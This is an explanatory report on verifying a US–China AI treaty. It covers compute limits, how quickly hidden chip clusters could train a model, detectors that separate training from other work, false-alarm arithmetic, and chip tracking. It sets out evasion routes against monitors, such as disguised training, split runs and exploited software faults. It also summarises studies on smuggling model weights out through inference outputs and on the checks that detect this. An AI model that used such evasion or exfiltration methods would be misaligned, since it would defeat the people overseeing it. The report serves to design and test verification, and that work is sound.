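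The dangerous level of training computation may be well above the legal limit. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations each. A state that secretly trained one more model of that size would break the draft agreement but might gain little. The dangerous level could be 10^25 operations or far more, and unlike with plutonium, no physical measurement can determine it. Negotiators would have to choose a figure and work out how much time it would give the verifier.

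The calculation needs only the number of chips, their speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice, known as utilisation:

operations = chips × speed × utilisation × time.

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. Each chip then performs about 989 trillion useful operations a second, or 8.5 × 10^19 a day. Reaching 10^24 operations takes about 11,700 chip-days, or 11.7 days with 1,000 chips. The next table gives the time for other cases.

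| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^23 operations | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | 20 years |
| 100 | 12 days | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |

Detection is timely only if it leaves enough of this time for a response. Under the draft, a state that receives a complaint has five days to explain itself, and must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to inspect. If the other side decides to inspect as soon as the five days end, inspectors can arrive six days after the complaint. To stop 1,000 hidden chips from reaching 10^24 operations, the verifier would have to become suspicious within the first 5.7 days of the run. With more than about 1,950 chips, the run would finish before inspectors arrived, even if the complaint were made as soon as the run began.

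Six days is optimistic because the council that approves inspections acts by consensus. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. Even after a successful inspection, governments might need weeks to agree on sanctions. If the whole response took 90 days, the verifier would have no time to detect a cluster of more than 130 chips at the 10^24 level, or 1,300 at the 10^25 level.

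A verifier therefore needs to find the chips before a training run starts, because waiting for signs of training will often be too late. The draft helps by making the hidden cluster itself a violation. A state also has to obtain, house and power the chips, which gives intelligence agencies more time to notice. Scher and colleagues think agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s but are unsure about one with 1,000. Chip registers alone would be too slow, because the draft requires states to update them every 90 days, and 1,000 hidden chips could complete seven runs of 10^24 operations in that time.

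The verifier has even less time to detect a breach of the limit on further training of older models. Scher and colleagues point out that 16 H100s, the largest cluster a state may leave unmonitored, would need two years to reach 10^24. At the same utilisation, those chips could reach the 10^23 limit for an older model in 73 days. Breaking that limit might matter more than a new run of 10^24, because the older model may already be stronger than any model a state could legally train from scratch. Further training often uses chips less efficiently, so reaching the limit could take longer than 73 days.

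A lower legal limit also gives the verifier more time, because a state that trains a model openly up to the limit has more left to do in secret. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 10^25 operations. If the limit were 9 × 10^24, the state could finish the training on 1,000 hidden chips in 12 days, but if the limit were 10^24, the same chips would need 105 days.

### Small breaches that add up

Ten thefts of 0.8 kg of plutonium give a state enough for a bomb, but ten small models do not usually make one large model. Computing operations add up only when they go into the same model. A state could arrange this in at least three ways without committing one obvious breach.

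A state could divide a training run between sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could let several sites of about 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together. The sites could be much smaller. Sixty clusters of 16 H100s have 960 chips in total, and no single cluster is large enough to require monitoring under the draft. If slow connections halved their efficiency, they could still reach 10^24 operations in 24 days. The draft therefore prohibits states from networking small clusters in this way or moving chips around to avoid monitoring. It also restricts research into decentralised training.

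A state could also divide the run over time. One hundred runs of just under 10^22 operations, each starting from the model the last one produced, add up to almost 10^24, but none would need approval on its own. To catch this, a verifier would have to count the operations that go into each model over its whole history, not only those in a single run.

The third option is to hide the run inside a large declared data centre. A site with 100,000 H100s provides 3 million chip-days in a 30-day month. A run of 10^24 operations uses 11,700 of them, or 0.4%. To rule out such a run, the verifier would have to account for more than 99.6% of the site's chip time. An unexplained 1% would be enough for two runs a month. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty at large reprocessing plants.

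### Why the thresholds wear out

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would soon take far fewer, and training it in breach of the limit would be easier to hide.

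| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | Time with 1,000 H100s | Time with 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 12 days | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 4 days | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 31 hours | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 10 hours | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 3.5 hours | 9 days |

A few months into the fifth year, the figure would fall below 10^22. A state could then train a model as capable as one trained at today's proposed limit without asking for approval.

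Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the operations needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, according to the same research. That equals almost two years of average progress. A similar jump would reduce the 12 days in the first row to less than two. If a state made such a discovery in secret, the verifier would not know that its deadline had changed.

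Faster chips make a cluster easier to hide, but they do not change the times in the table, because the draft counts chips by speed. If a future chip were as fast as four H100s, a state would need to conceal only 250 of them instead of 1,000 H100s, and they would probably use less electricity.

Scher and colleagues respond by restricting research on better algorithms and chips. They would also let the head of the agreement's technical body lower the limits immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, so either the United States or China could reverse it. Repeated cuts would eventually make the limits cover ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

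This erosion matters most if the treaty aims to keep every model below a dangerous level of capability. If it aims only to stop one side from gaining a large lead, published improvements do less harm, because both sides can use them in their legal models. A run ten times over the limit would still use ten times as many operations as the other side's largest legal run.

### Why compute is only a proxy

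Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose to limit compute instead because a developer can estimate the number of operations in advance and an inspector can check the estimate.

A compute limit would prohibit a large medical research model that posed little danger, which is why the draft allows exemptions. It would also permit a dangerous small model trained with an unusually good method. People can also get more from a model without further training, for example by finding a better way to write its instructions or letting it perform more computation before it answers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that even if a verifier can prove that a developer stayed below a limit, someone still has to show that the limit reduces the intended risk.

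The draft's partial remedy is to test declared models and adjust the limits as inspectors learn what models of each size can do. Inspectors who rely on these tests could misjudge a violator's model if it used a better algorithm than any they had seen, much as American seismologists misjudged Soviet nuclear tests by using a formula based on Nevada explosions.

### Agreements that warn and agreements that cap

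The acceptable delay in detecting a breach depends on the agreement's purpose. The September agreement is meant to give warning. Scher and colleagues suggest further steps of this kind, with the two governments notifying each other of major training runs and deployments and exchanging confidential annual reports on their most important systems.

Under such an agreement, both sides continue their own development. If one side conceals a training run and the other discovers it three months later, the second side has lost three months in which it could have improved its defences, but keeping its promises has not put it behind. Detection within several months may therefore be good enough. Incidents in progress, such as an AI system attacking computer networks, need faster detection because a warning may be useful for only a few hours.

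An agreement that caps capability allows less delay in detecting a breach, because the side that complies gives up development it would otherwise have done. The acceptable delay depends partly on who was ahead. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading Chinese company would need about six months to catch up if American companies stopped, while Trump claims a lead of at least a year. If either is right, a secret Chinese training run would first have to close that gap, while a secret American run would widen it from the first day. China might therefore insist on faster detection than the United States.

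If a breach could produce a decisive lead, a verifier could tolerate almost no delay in detecting it, because the other side might be unable to respond once the model was finished. Scher and colleagues argue that no secret effort to build superintelligence can be allowed to succeed, even once. A training run just above 10^24 operations is unlikely to produce such a lead, because many existing models used more, but a much larger run might.

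A treaty could therefore set a different deadline for each size of breach. It might allow the verifier several months to find a single run slightly above 10^24 operations, but require it to find any cluster able to reach 10^25 before the cluster could do so. If a response took 90 days, the second rule would give the verifier 27 days from the start of training to find a cluster of 1,000 H100s. The verifier would have to find a cluster of 10,000 at least 78 days before training began.

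## How often would AI monitoring miss a breach or raise a false alarm?

Researchers could tell training from other work with about 97 to 98% accuracy by measuring the activity of single AI chips. When they disguised the training in a way that was new to the detector, the detection rate sometimes fell below 50%. One detector wrongly flagged 3% of honest work, which could mean hundreds of false alarms a day at a site with 10,000 chips. No comparable miss rate exists for hidden data centres, because no treaty has yet required anyone to look for them.

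### Four tasks and the weakest one

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the verifier's work into four tasks, each with its own evidence and sources of error.

| Task | Main evidence | Why it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Check that the state reports its declared uses accurately | Re-runs of sampled work, records of data sent between chips | Honest re-runs differ slightly |
| Check that declared uses obey the rules | Tests of models, inspection of code and training data | A test may not bring out everything a model can do |
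| Check that declared data centres do nothing else | Power readings, chip sensors, network records | Chips vary in the energy they use per operation, and training can resemble permitted work |
| Check that no hidden clusters exist | Chip counts, satellite and energy data, whistleblowers, intelligence | The first count may be incomplete, and a small site shows few signs |

As with the six routes in the earlier example, a state that wants to cheat will exploit the task the verifier does worst, so overall detection is only about as good as the verifier's performance on that task.

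The same paper proposes six "layers" of monitoring: security features inside chips, devices that copy network traffic, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Layers that cover the same task reinforce each other. If three independent layers each have a 30% chance of finding a hidden cluster, there is a 66% chance that at least one will find it. But whistleblower programmes and interviews are not independent, because both rely on the same staff, so a loyal workforce could defeat both.

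False alarms add up across every task, not only the weakest. If each of four tasks wrongly flags a complying state once every two years on average, the state faces two false alarms a year. A verifier that adds another sensor to a task it already does well may therefore get more false alarms without better overall detection.

The first and third tasks also depend on each other. An operator who trains a forbidden model in a declared data centre can either leave the chip time unexplained, which power readings may reveal, or claim that the chips were doing something permitted. To catch a false claim, the verifier has to check the claim itself.

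### Re-running declared work

Cankaya proposes a way to do this without revealing the operator's secrets. Network taps copy the data that passes between chips and turn each record into a hash, a short digital fingerprint. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the records. Later the verifier picks some records at random, and the operator must enter them into a secure computer that repeats the work and compares the results. An operator who altered a record after it was picked would be caught, because the hash would no longer match.

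A verifier that reruns honest work will not always get the same output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using random numbers to choose among the likely ones. The verifier can reuse the same random numbers if it knows the seed, the value that generated them. But chips round their calculations, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. When the choice between two tokens is close, a tiny difference in rounding can change it, and the two texts may have little in common from then on.

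*DiFR* (2025) avoids this problem by having the verifier feed the claimed text through a reference copy of the model instead of generating a new text. At each token, the verifier measures how far the claimed text differs from what the reference copy would have produced. A single mismatch may come from rounding, but consistent mismatches suggest that the operator used another model or other settings.

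*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports tests of this kind of check against an attacker who controls a server and hides the model's weights, the numbers that define it, inside ordinary answers. For a model with 30 billion weights, the check cut the information an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5% of what was possible without it, so a theft that would otherwise take a day would take more than 200 days. The probability of a false alarm was below 1%. Detecting a treaty breach is a different task, but the verifier would also need to know whether the declared model produced the output.

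A false-alarm probability just below 1% is still high for a treaty. Cankaya expects a verifier to screen millions of pieces of work a day, even if it samples sparsely. If 1% of a million honest pieces failed to match, the verifier would have 10,000 false alarms a day, and even a rate of one in a million would produce one a day.

The verifier can keep small false-alarm probabilities from building up over repeated checks by adding up evidence over many answers before it raises an alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) uses a test that works like a series of bets against the operator's honesty. The verifier starts with an imaginary $1. If the operator is honest, the bets are at best fair, so the stake has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000. If the verifier raises an alarm only at $1,000, the chance of any false alarm is therefore at most 0.1% over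 the whole life of the test.

In return, the verifier may have to wait longer for an alarm. On all four models, the test quickly caught attackers who ignored the random seed. After 250 answers, it still had not caught some who took the seed into account and leaked information very slowly. Such an attacker would need a long time to steal a whole model but could still get a small secret out.

These experiments all concern inference, the use of a finished model. Checking a claimed training run is harder, because the verifier can practically repeat only parts of it. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, recognising code and data designed to pass such a partial check is an open research problem. The verifier would also need computers that both governments trust not to leak the work, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

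### Testing whether declared work obeys the rules

Some rules, such as a limit on training operations, are easy to apply once the records are accurate, so most of the error comes from the records.

Rules about what a model can do are much harder to check. Scher and Thiergart describe three problems: ensuring that testers receive the real model, protecting both sides' secrets during the test, and designing a test that works. Some chips have secure areas that can run only code both sides have approved. This helps with the first two problems, but existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Even perfect chips would not solve the third problem, because the science of testing models is at an early stage.

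If testers make 1,000 attempts to get dangerous help from a model and all fail, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of similar attempts would succeed. That still allows up to about 3,000 successes in a million attempts. The calculation assumes that future users will ask the same kinds of question, but a determined user may find a better approach than the testers did.

Researchers cannot measure how often a test misses a dangerous model, because they have no set of models whose abilities they already know in full. Negotiators therefore have no miss rate for these tests to put into a treaty.

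### Telling training from permitted work

The third task is the best measured, because researchers can run forbidden work on their own chips and check whether a detector catches it. Training leaves physical traces. It takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same amount of text, because the chips must also calculate how to adjust the model. In a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, often about once a second, so their power use rises and falls together.

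Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the sensors built into Nvidia chips to record nine values, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. They also played both attacker and defender over five rounds. In each round, the attacker invented new ways to disguise training, and the defender retrained the detector on them. In the last round, the attacker could study the detector.

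Two other studies used a probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded 930 five-second samples of ordinary work and taught software to sort them into training, inference and non-AI work. They then tested it on 680 samples of disguised training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, taught software only what the declared work looked like, with no examples of training, so that it would flag anything else.

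In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied the power supply of a whole data centre, but only in simulation. Their detector searches for the regular pulse in power use that training causes and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down.

| Method | Ordinary training detected | Hardest disguise detected | Errors on honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in sensors, nine chip types | 98.9% | 43% | 3.06% wrongly flagged |
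| Probe that sorts work into types, one chip | 94–100% | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule | Overall accuracy of 97% |
| Probe that compares work with the declaration, one chip | 100% | At least 99.9% | 0.6% of samples wrongly flagged while the chip generated text |
| Meter for a whole data centre, simulated | At least 96% of five-minute periods | 27% of five-minute periods, 87% of runs within a day | 1% of periods, or about 0.1% of day-long runs |

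The results for disguised training depend mainly on whether the detector has seen the disguise before. Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught every disguise included in its training. It caught 43 to 87% when the disguise was new to it and exploited knowledge of an earlier version of the detector. Before retraining, it caught as little as 6% of one such disguise. A treaty verifier could also face a disguise before it has a chance to retrain its detector, since a state can prepare its disguise in private and use it only once.

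Rahman and Tajdari regard an attacker who knows this much as a disaster scenario, comparable to the theft of the detector from the regulator. Their results were much better for training spread over several chips, where the detection rate was at least 99.6% even for unfamiliar disguises. That is encouraging because a large model needs many chips, but they tested groups of at most eight, and the attacker who could study the detector worked on single chips.

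Their results also depend on readings that a state could falsify. The built-in sensors report through software the operator controls, so the verifier would need chips that prevent tampering. A probe owned by the verifier avoids this problem but requires access to the building. Disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests.

### When a quiet monitor has stopped working

Kimpson's detector has the best figures in the table. It found all 188 episodes of training hidden in permitted work, usually within about three seconds. But the disguises were not adjusted to evade the detector, and the tests left out the disguise that had worked best in the earlier studies. The model was also tiny by current standards, with 168 million weights, and ran on one chip.

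The method depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work, which the verifier has to make on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson tested a recording that left out idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. This failure is a nuisance, but the verifier would at least notice it.

In another version, idle time was missing from the examples of normal work but present in the recordings that set the alarm threshold. The threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on honest work. When those recordings contained a small amount of training, the effect was similar. After a year without alarms, a verifier would not know whether the state had complied or the monitor had failed.

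The verifier can test for this by running some known training and checking that the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of this training, and the one with the misplaced idle time flagged 0.17% of it. Some faulty monitors still flagged obvious training but missed disguised training, so the known training has to resemble whatever a violator might hide.

### From one chip to ten thousand

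A detector that makes few errors in experiments can still raise mostly false alarms at a large site where few chips are secretly training. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiments, about 97% of the detector's flags were right, partly because 62% of the runs were training. Suppose a verifier checks 10,000 chips once a day and 10 of them are secretly training. At the same error rates, it would flag those 10 and about 306 others, so only 3% of its flags would be right.

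Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The true rate could be much higher or lower, because the chip was idle for most of those hours. It generated text for less than half an hour. That raised no alarms, but the test was too short to rule out a rate of six false alarms an hour. An alarm shows only that the work did not match the declaration, since the monitor reacted just as strongly to undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI.

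A verifier can do much better by counting flags across many chips. A run of 10^24 operations, spread over a month, would occupy about 390 H100s. A detector that caught the disguise on only 43% of them would still flag 168. At a site with 10,000 chips, the total number of flags would rise from about 306 to about 460. If errors on different chips were independent, the total would usually vary by less than 40 by chance, so the verifier would almost certainly notice the increase.

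But the errors may well be correlated. A disguise that gets past the detector on one chip may get past it on all 390, and a software update may trigger false alarms on thousands of compliant chips on the same day. None of these experiments measured how often errors at a large site would coincide, which matters more for a treaty than another percentage point of accuracy on one chip.

### Watching a whole data centre

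A meter on the main power supply avoids the need for a probe on every chip. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The detector worked well against nearly all of the eight kinds of disguise they tried, but the strongest hid 73% of five-minute periods from it.

Over a longer time the detector does better, because training has to continue for days. Kimpson and colleagues combined the periods with the same kind of betting test as in the study of stolen weights. For each period they calculated p, the chance that an honest site would look at least as suspicious, and multiplied the stake by

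1 / (2√p).

A period with p = 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, and an unremarkable one with p = 0.5 shrinks it by about 30%. Five periods in a row with p = 0.01 are enough to turn $1 into more than $1,000 and raise an alarm.

With this test, the detector caught 44% of the best-disguised runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of honest work. Watching longer would not catch all the rest, because in 25 of the 200 disguised runs the evidence did not build up. But in a small training experiment, this disguise nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same result. A 12-day run would take about 23 days, which would give the verifier more time to find it another way.

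The 0.1% limit on false alarms applies to one continuous test. If the verifier started again each day with a new $1, an honest site would have about a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Real data centres would also have sources of error that the simulation left out. A chip's power control can produce a slow pulse, and so can permitted work that processes requests in large batches. An honest operator who ran such work every day might trigger the alarm every day. The verifier could keep a list of known innocent pulses for each site, but an operator who knew the list could try to make training look like one of them. Operators may also install batteries to smooth a site's demand for the sake of the power grid, and these could hide the pulse completely unless the verifier put a meter behind them.

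The simulation also assumed that the hidden run used a large share of the site's power, and Kimpson and colleagues tested no share below 20%. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the month-long run described above would use about 0.4%. It would reach 20% only if the verifier metered each group of about 2,000 chips separately and the operator kept the whole run within one group.

### What an energy total can rule out

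A verifier could also ignore the pattern and compare total energy with declared work. If the chips used more energy than the work required, they must have done something else. But the energy needed for one operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured a 25-fold range on an Nvidia A100, mostly because some number formats are much more precise than others. Even with the format fixed at 16 bits, the energy varied by a factor of two depending on the data.

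An operator can exploit this range by doing the declared work cheaply and spending the energy it saves on hidden work. The most it can hide is

hidden operations = ((E_high − E_low) × D + U) / E_hidden,

where D is the number of declared operations, E_high and E_low are the most and least energy each could plausibly need, U is the uncertainty about energy used for everything else, and E_hidden is the least energy a hidden operation could need.

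In picojoules (trillionths of a joule), the measured values were 2.19 for E_high, 1.10 for E_low and 0.51 for E_hidden. If the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity, the first part of the formula allows hidden work equal to (2.19 − 1.10) × 42% / 0.51, or 90% of capacity. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power, about 41 watts, adds another 26%. The total, 116%, can exceed 100% because the hidden work can use a faster number format than the declared work.

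A real operator might not achieve this worst case, but Kimpson and colleagues worked out a schedule that would hide at least 41%. If the verifier can re-run the declared work under the same conditions and impose every other restriction they considered, the limit falls to 5.9%. They measured these values on individual chips in a laboratory and relied on the chips' own energy counters, so a treaty verifier might do worse.

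Even 5.9% is far too much for the draft treaty's limit. At a site with 100,000 H100s, that share would allow about 15 runs of 10^24 operations a month. An energy total can therefore show that a site is not used mainly for secret work, but it cannot be used to enforce a limit that low.

Physical restrictions could make the problem easier. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with only slow connections between them. The connections could carry text for users but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would then check cables instead of interpreting power readings. Better methods for training over slow connections would weaken this safeguard.

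A customer could split a training run among several cloud companies to stay below a reporting limit. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument by Seferis and Fist that the companies could detect this by comparing what they know. The comparison works only if each company can recognise training on its own chips, so the error rates above apply here too.

### Chips that nobody declared

These instruments can only detect activity at sites the verifier knows about, just as nuclear inspectors can't take samples at a secret plant. Scher and Thiergart advise verifiers to concentrate on tracking chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. A state can spread a training run over many buildings, but the most advanced chips come from a few factories. Inspectors would count existing chips, follow new ones from the factory and use cameras to check that none leave their declared sites.

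Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer messages from servers in known places, and since no signal travels faster than light, a quick answer would prove that the chip was near the server. Someone who extracted the secret key that a chip uses to sign its answers could fake its location, so this method too depends on chips that resist tampering.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium in pipes because each is a separate item. Most of the error would come from chips missing from the first count, such as smuggled chips or those that owners had reported as broken. If a state had a million H100s and the count missed 1%, the state could hide 10,000, enough to perform 10^24 operations in 28 hours. To keep the hidden number below 1,000, the count would have to cover more than 99.9% of the chips.

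Satellites and electricity records offer a separate check, but small clusters don't stand out. With its server and cooling, an H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 1,000 of them use about as much electricity as 1,000 American homes, and less than many factories. Suppose a country has 5,000 buildings that use about that much electricity, and one of them hides a cluster. If analysts wrongly suspect 2% of the others, they will have about 100 false alarms to investigate, and they could still miss the building with the cluster.

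People who work on the project may report it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but rates their effectiveness as "unclear" because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. If 100 people know about a secret site and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it each year, the chance of at least one report is 63% over a year and about 3% over a 12-day training run. With 20 carefully chosen people, the yearly chance falls to 18%.

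Most of the chance of detecting a hidden cluster therefore comes in the months when the state collects chips and prepares the building. The next table shows how the total chance grows over time if the verifier has the same chance of finding the site each month, independent of the other months.

| Chance of detection each month | Within 6 months | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
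| 1% | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| 5% | 26% | 46% | 71% |
| 10% | 47% | 72% | 92% |

The monthly chance of detection matters most, and it is a guess. It probably falls over time, because construction and deliveries are more visible than a finished building, and an analyst who has dismissed a site as a warehouse may not look at it again. The later columns could therefore be too optimistic.

The closest thing to a published estimate is the judgment by Scher and colleagues, mentioned earlier, that agencies could probably find 10,000 H100s but perhaps not 1,000. They did not derive it from a test. A government could run one by setting up mock secret sites and asking its own agencies to find them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends similar exercises, pilot programmes and mock attacks, for AI monitoring in general. Such tests would be slow and expensive, and a few would not prove much.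 If the agencies found all of ten mock sites, the government could be 95% confident only that their chance of finding a site was above 74%, and only for sites hidden in similar ways.

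## How would an error budget for an AI treaty be worked out?

Negotiators would have to follow each suspicion from the first alarm to the final verdict, because every stage removes some false alarms and misses some real breaches. In the budget below, a verifier checks 200 data centres a day. About once in 55 years, it wrongly concludes that one has broken the rules. It correctly identifies 84% of breaches that last 90 days. All the inputs are round numbers chosen for the example. Both results would be much worse if one software fault could affect many sites.

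### From 73,000 checks to one false finding

Suppose an agreement covers 100 declared data centres in the United States and 100 in China, and software checks each one daily for forbidden training. That makes 73,000 checks a year. If every site complies, a false-alarm probability of 1% per check produces 730 false alarms a year, and 0.01% produces about 7.

After an alarm, the verifier asks the operator for an explanation. Suppose this clears 95% of false alarms, and inspectors then visit the remaining sites and clear 95% of the false alarms that are left. Any false alarm that neither step clears becomes a false finding, meaning the verifier wrongly concludes that the site broke the rules.

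| False-alarm probability per check | False alarms a year | Left after clarification | Left after inspection | Average time between false findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 730 | 36.5 | 1.8 | 7 months |
| 0.1% | 73 | 3.7 | 0.18 | 5.5 years |
| 0.01% | 7.3 | 0.37 | 0.018 | 55 years |

Even in the bottom row, where false findings come an average of 55 years apart, there is a 17% chance of at least one in the first ten years.

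A false-alarm rate as low as 0.01% is also hard to confirm. The verifier would need about 30,000 checks without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.01%. With one check a day at each of 200 sites, that takes 150 days, and the verifier would have to know that every site was complying during that time.

Staff costs are a smaller obstacle. If two specialists spend a week on each alarm, 730 alarms would occupy about 30 people all year. Senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 or more, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. At that salary, 30 people might cost $15 million a year, which is little compared with the cost of 200 data centres. The more serious problem is that innocent operators would have to explain their work to a rival government's inspectors 730 times a year.

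### Breaches that slip through

For misses, take a secret run of 10^24 operations inside one of the declared sites. Spread over 90 days, it would need about 130 H100s. If each daily check has a 3% chance of flagging it, the chance of at least one alarm is

1 − 0.97^90 = 94%.

The later stages can also make mistakes. If clarification and inspection each wrongly clear 5% of real breaches, the chance of a correct finding is 94% × 95% × 95%, or about 85%.

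The 84% figure assumes that once the verifier has cleared the activity, it ignores further alarms about it. If it judged each alarm separately, with a new 5% chance of error at each stage, the figure would rise to about 92%. But an operator whose cover story worked once will probably use it again, so 84% is the safer estimate.

The finding also has to come in time. Daley warns that detecting a run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". If the later stages take 30 days, only an alarm in the first 60 days is useful.

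| Days needed for clarification and inspection | Days left for the first alarm | Chance of an alarm in time | Chance of a correct finding in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 94% | 84% |
| 6 | 84 | 92% | 83% |
| 30 | 60 | 84% | 76% |
| 60 | 30 | 60% | 54% |

A complaint and an inspection would take at least six days under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Checking more often would also help. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that making most methods several times faster would raise their cost by about the same factor. In this budget, more frequent checks would also multiply the false alarms unless the verifier tightened the threshold.

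### A looser first check

The verifier can catch more breaches by lowering the alarm threshold. In the scoring system from the first section, a threshold of 3.72 gives a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, and a breach that scores 1.84 on average has a 3% chance of detection per check. Lowering the threshold to 3.09 raises the chance of a false alarm to 0.1% and the chance of detection to about 11%.

That change alone would produce a false finding every 5.5 years. To prevent this, the verifier could add a second inspection by another team with different instruments. This inspection would also clear 95% of false alarms and wrongly clear 5% of real breaches. The next table assumes all the later stages fit into 30 days.

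| Design | False alarms a year | First inspections of innocent sites a year | Average time between false findings | Correct finding in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% per check, one inspection | 7 | 0.4 | 55 years | 76% |
| 0.1% per check, one inspection | 73 | 4 | 5.5 years | 90% |
| 0.1% per check, two inspections | 73 | 4 | 110 years | 86% |

The design in the bottom row makes fewer errors of both kinds than the one in the top row, but it subjects innocent operators to ten times as many questions and inspections. Bell curves are often unreliable this far from the average, so a real verifier would have to measure these rates.

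### When errors arrive together

In the calculation so far, each false alarm has been a separate accident. But the 200 sites would probably run the same monitoring software, and one faulty update could flag all of them on the same morning. If this happened once every 27 years and there were no other false alarms, the average would still be about 7 a year.

A verifier that assumed errors were independent would expect three or more false alarms on one day only about once in 2,000 years, so it could easily mistake 200 at once for proof of a coordinated breach. A sensible verifier would suspect the software first. It could test this by running the same update on a small cluster of its own that does only permitted work.

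If the update is at fault, the verifier may dismiss all 200 alarms together, including any real ones. A state that learned of a faulty update, or caused one, could start a forbidden run that day.

The calculation also assumes that errors in monitoring, clarification and inspection are independent. Suppose 1% of false alarms come from a fault that all three stages share, for example because the inspectors use the same software as the daily monitor. The later stages would not catch these alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per check and one inspection, the average time between false findings would fall from 55 years to 11.

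Misses can be correlated too. The 94% in the budget assumes that each of the 90 days brings an independent 3% chance of detecting the run. Suppose instead that the software has a 6% chance per day of detecting half of all disguises and no chance of detecting the other half. The average is still 3% a day, but the chance of an alarm within 90 days falls to 50%, and longer monitoring would barely raise it.

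Separate teams could write the software for each stage, which would make shared faults less likely. The detectors might still make the same mistakes if the teams trained them on the same examples.

### Chips outside the 200 sites

The budget does not cover undeclared data centres. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of compute needed for a breach falls. The verifier can have the power cut at a declared site as a last resort, but not at a site it has not found.

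The research group Epoch AI has reportedly located the buildings that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but not the other 4.5 million. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and used public sources, so governments that exchanged declarations should do much better. But satellites may fail to identify sites with fewer than about 10,000 H100s, and the treaty breach considered in the error budget needs only 130.

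If the treaty tracks every new chip, the verifier needs to search for hidden ones mainly when the agreement begins. The error budget for that search would then be a number of missing chips, not a yearly rate. To keep that number below 130, the first count could miss no more than about 6 chips in every million.

A state will cheat where detection is least likely. If hidden sites had only a 20% chance of discovery, then raising the chance of a correct finding at declared sites from 84% to 90% would add almost no protection.

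### Responses short of an accusation

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists five responses to ambiguous evidence, each more costly and confrontational than the one before.

| Response | What the verifier does | Main cost if the state is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | Asks for an explanation | Staff time |
| Focused investigation | Checks more chips, work or staff at the suspicious site | Disruption at that site |
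| More intrusive checks | Lets tests reveal more than a yes or no, or lets people read records that only software normally sees | Exposure of secrets |
| Temporary pause | Demands that the state switch off some or all of its AI clusters | Lost computing time |
| Partial penalty | Imposes part of a penalty, or imposes it with some probability | Undeserved punishment |

Focused investigations also give operators a reason to keep good records, since sloppy records bring more inspectors. For more intrusive checks, the inspected state's own employees would read the records at first. The verifier would read the code itself only in a serious case, because doing so would break the promise of confidentiality.

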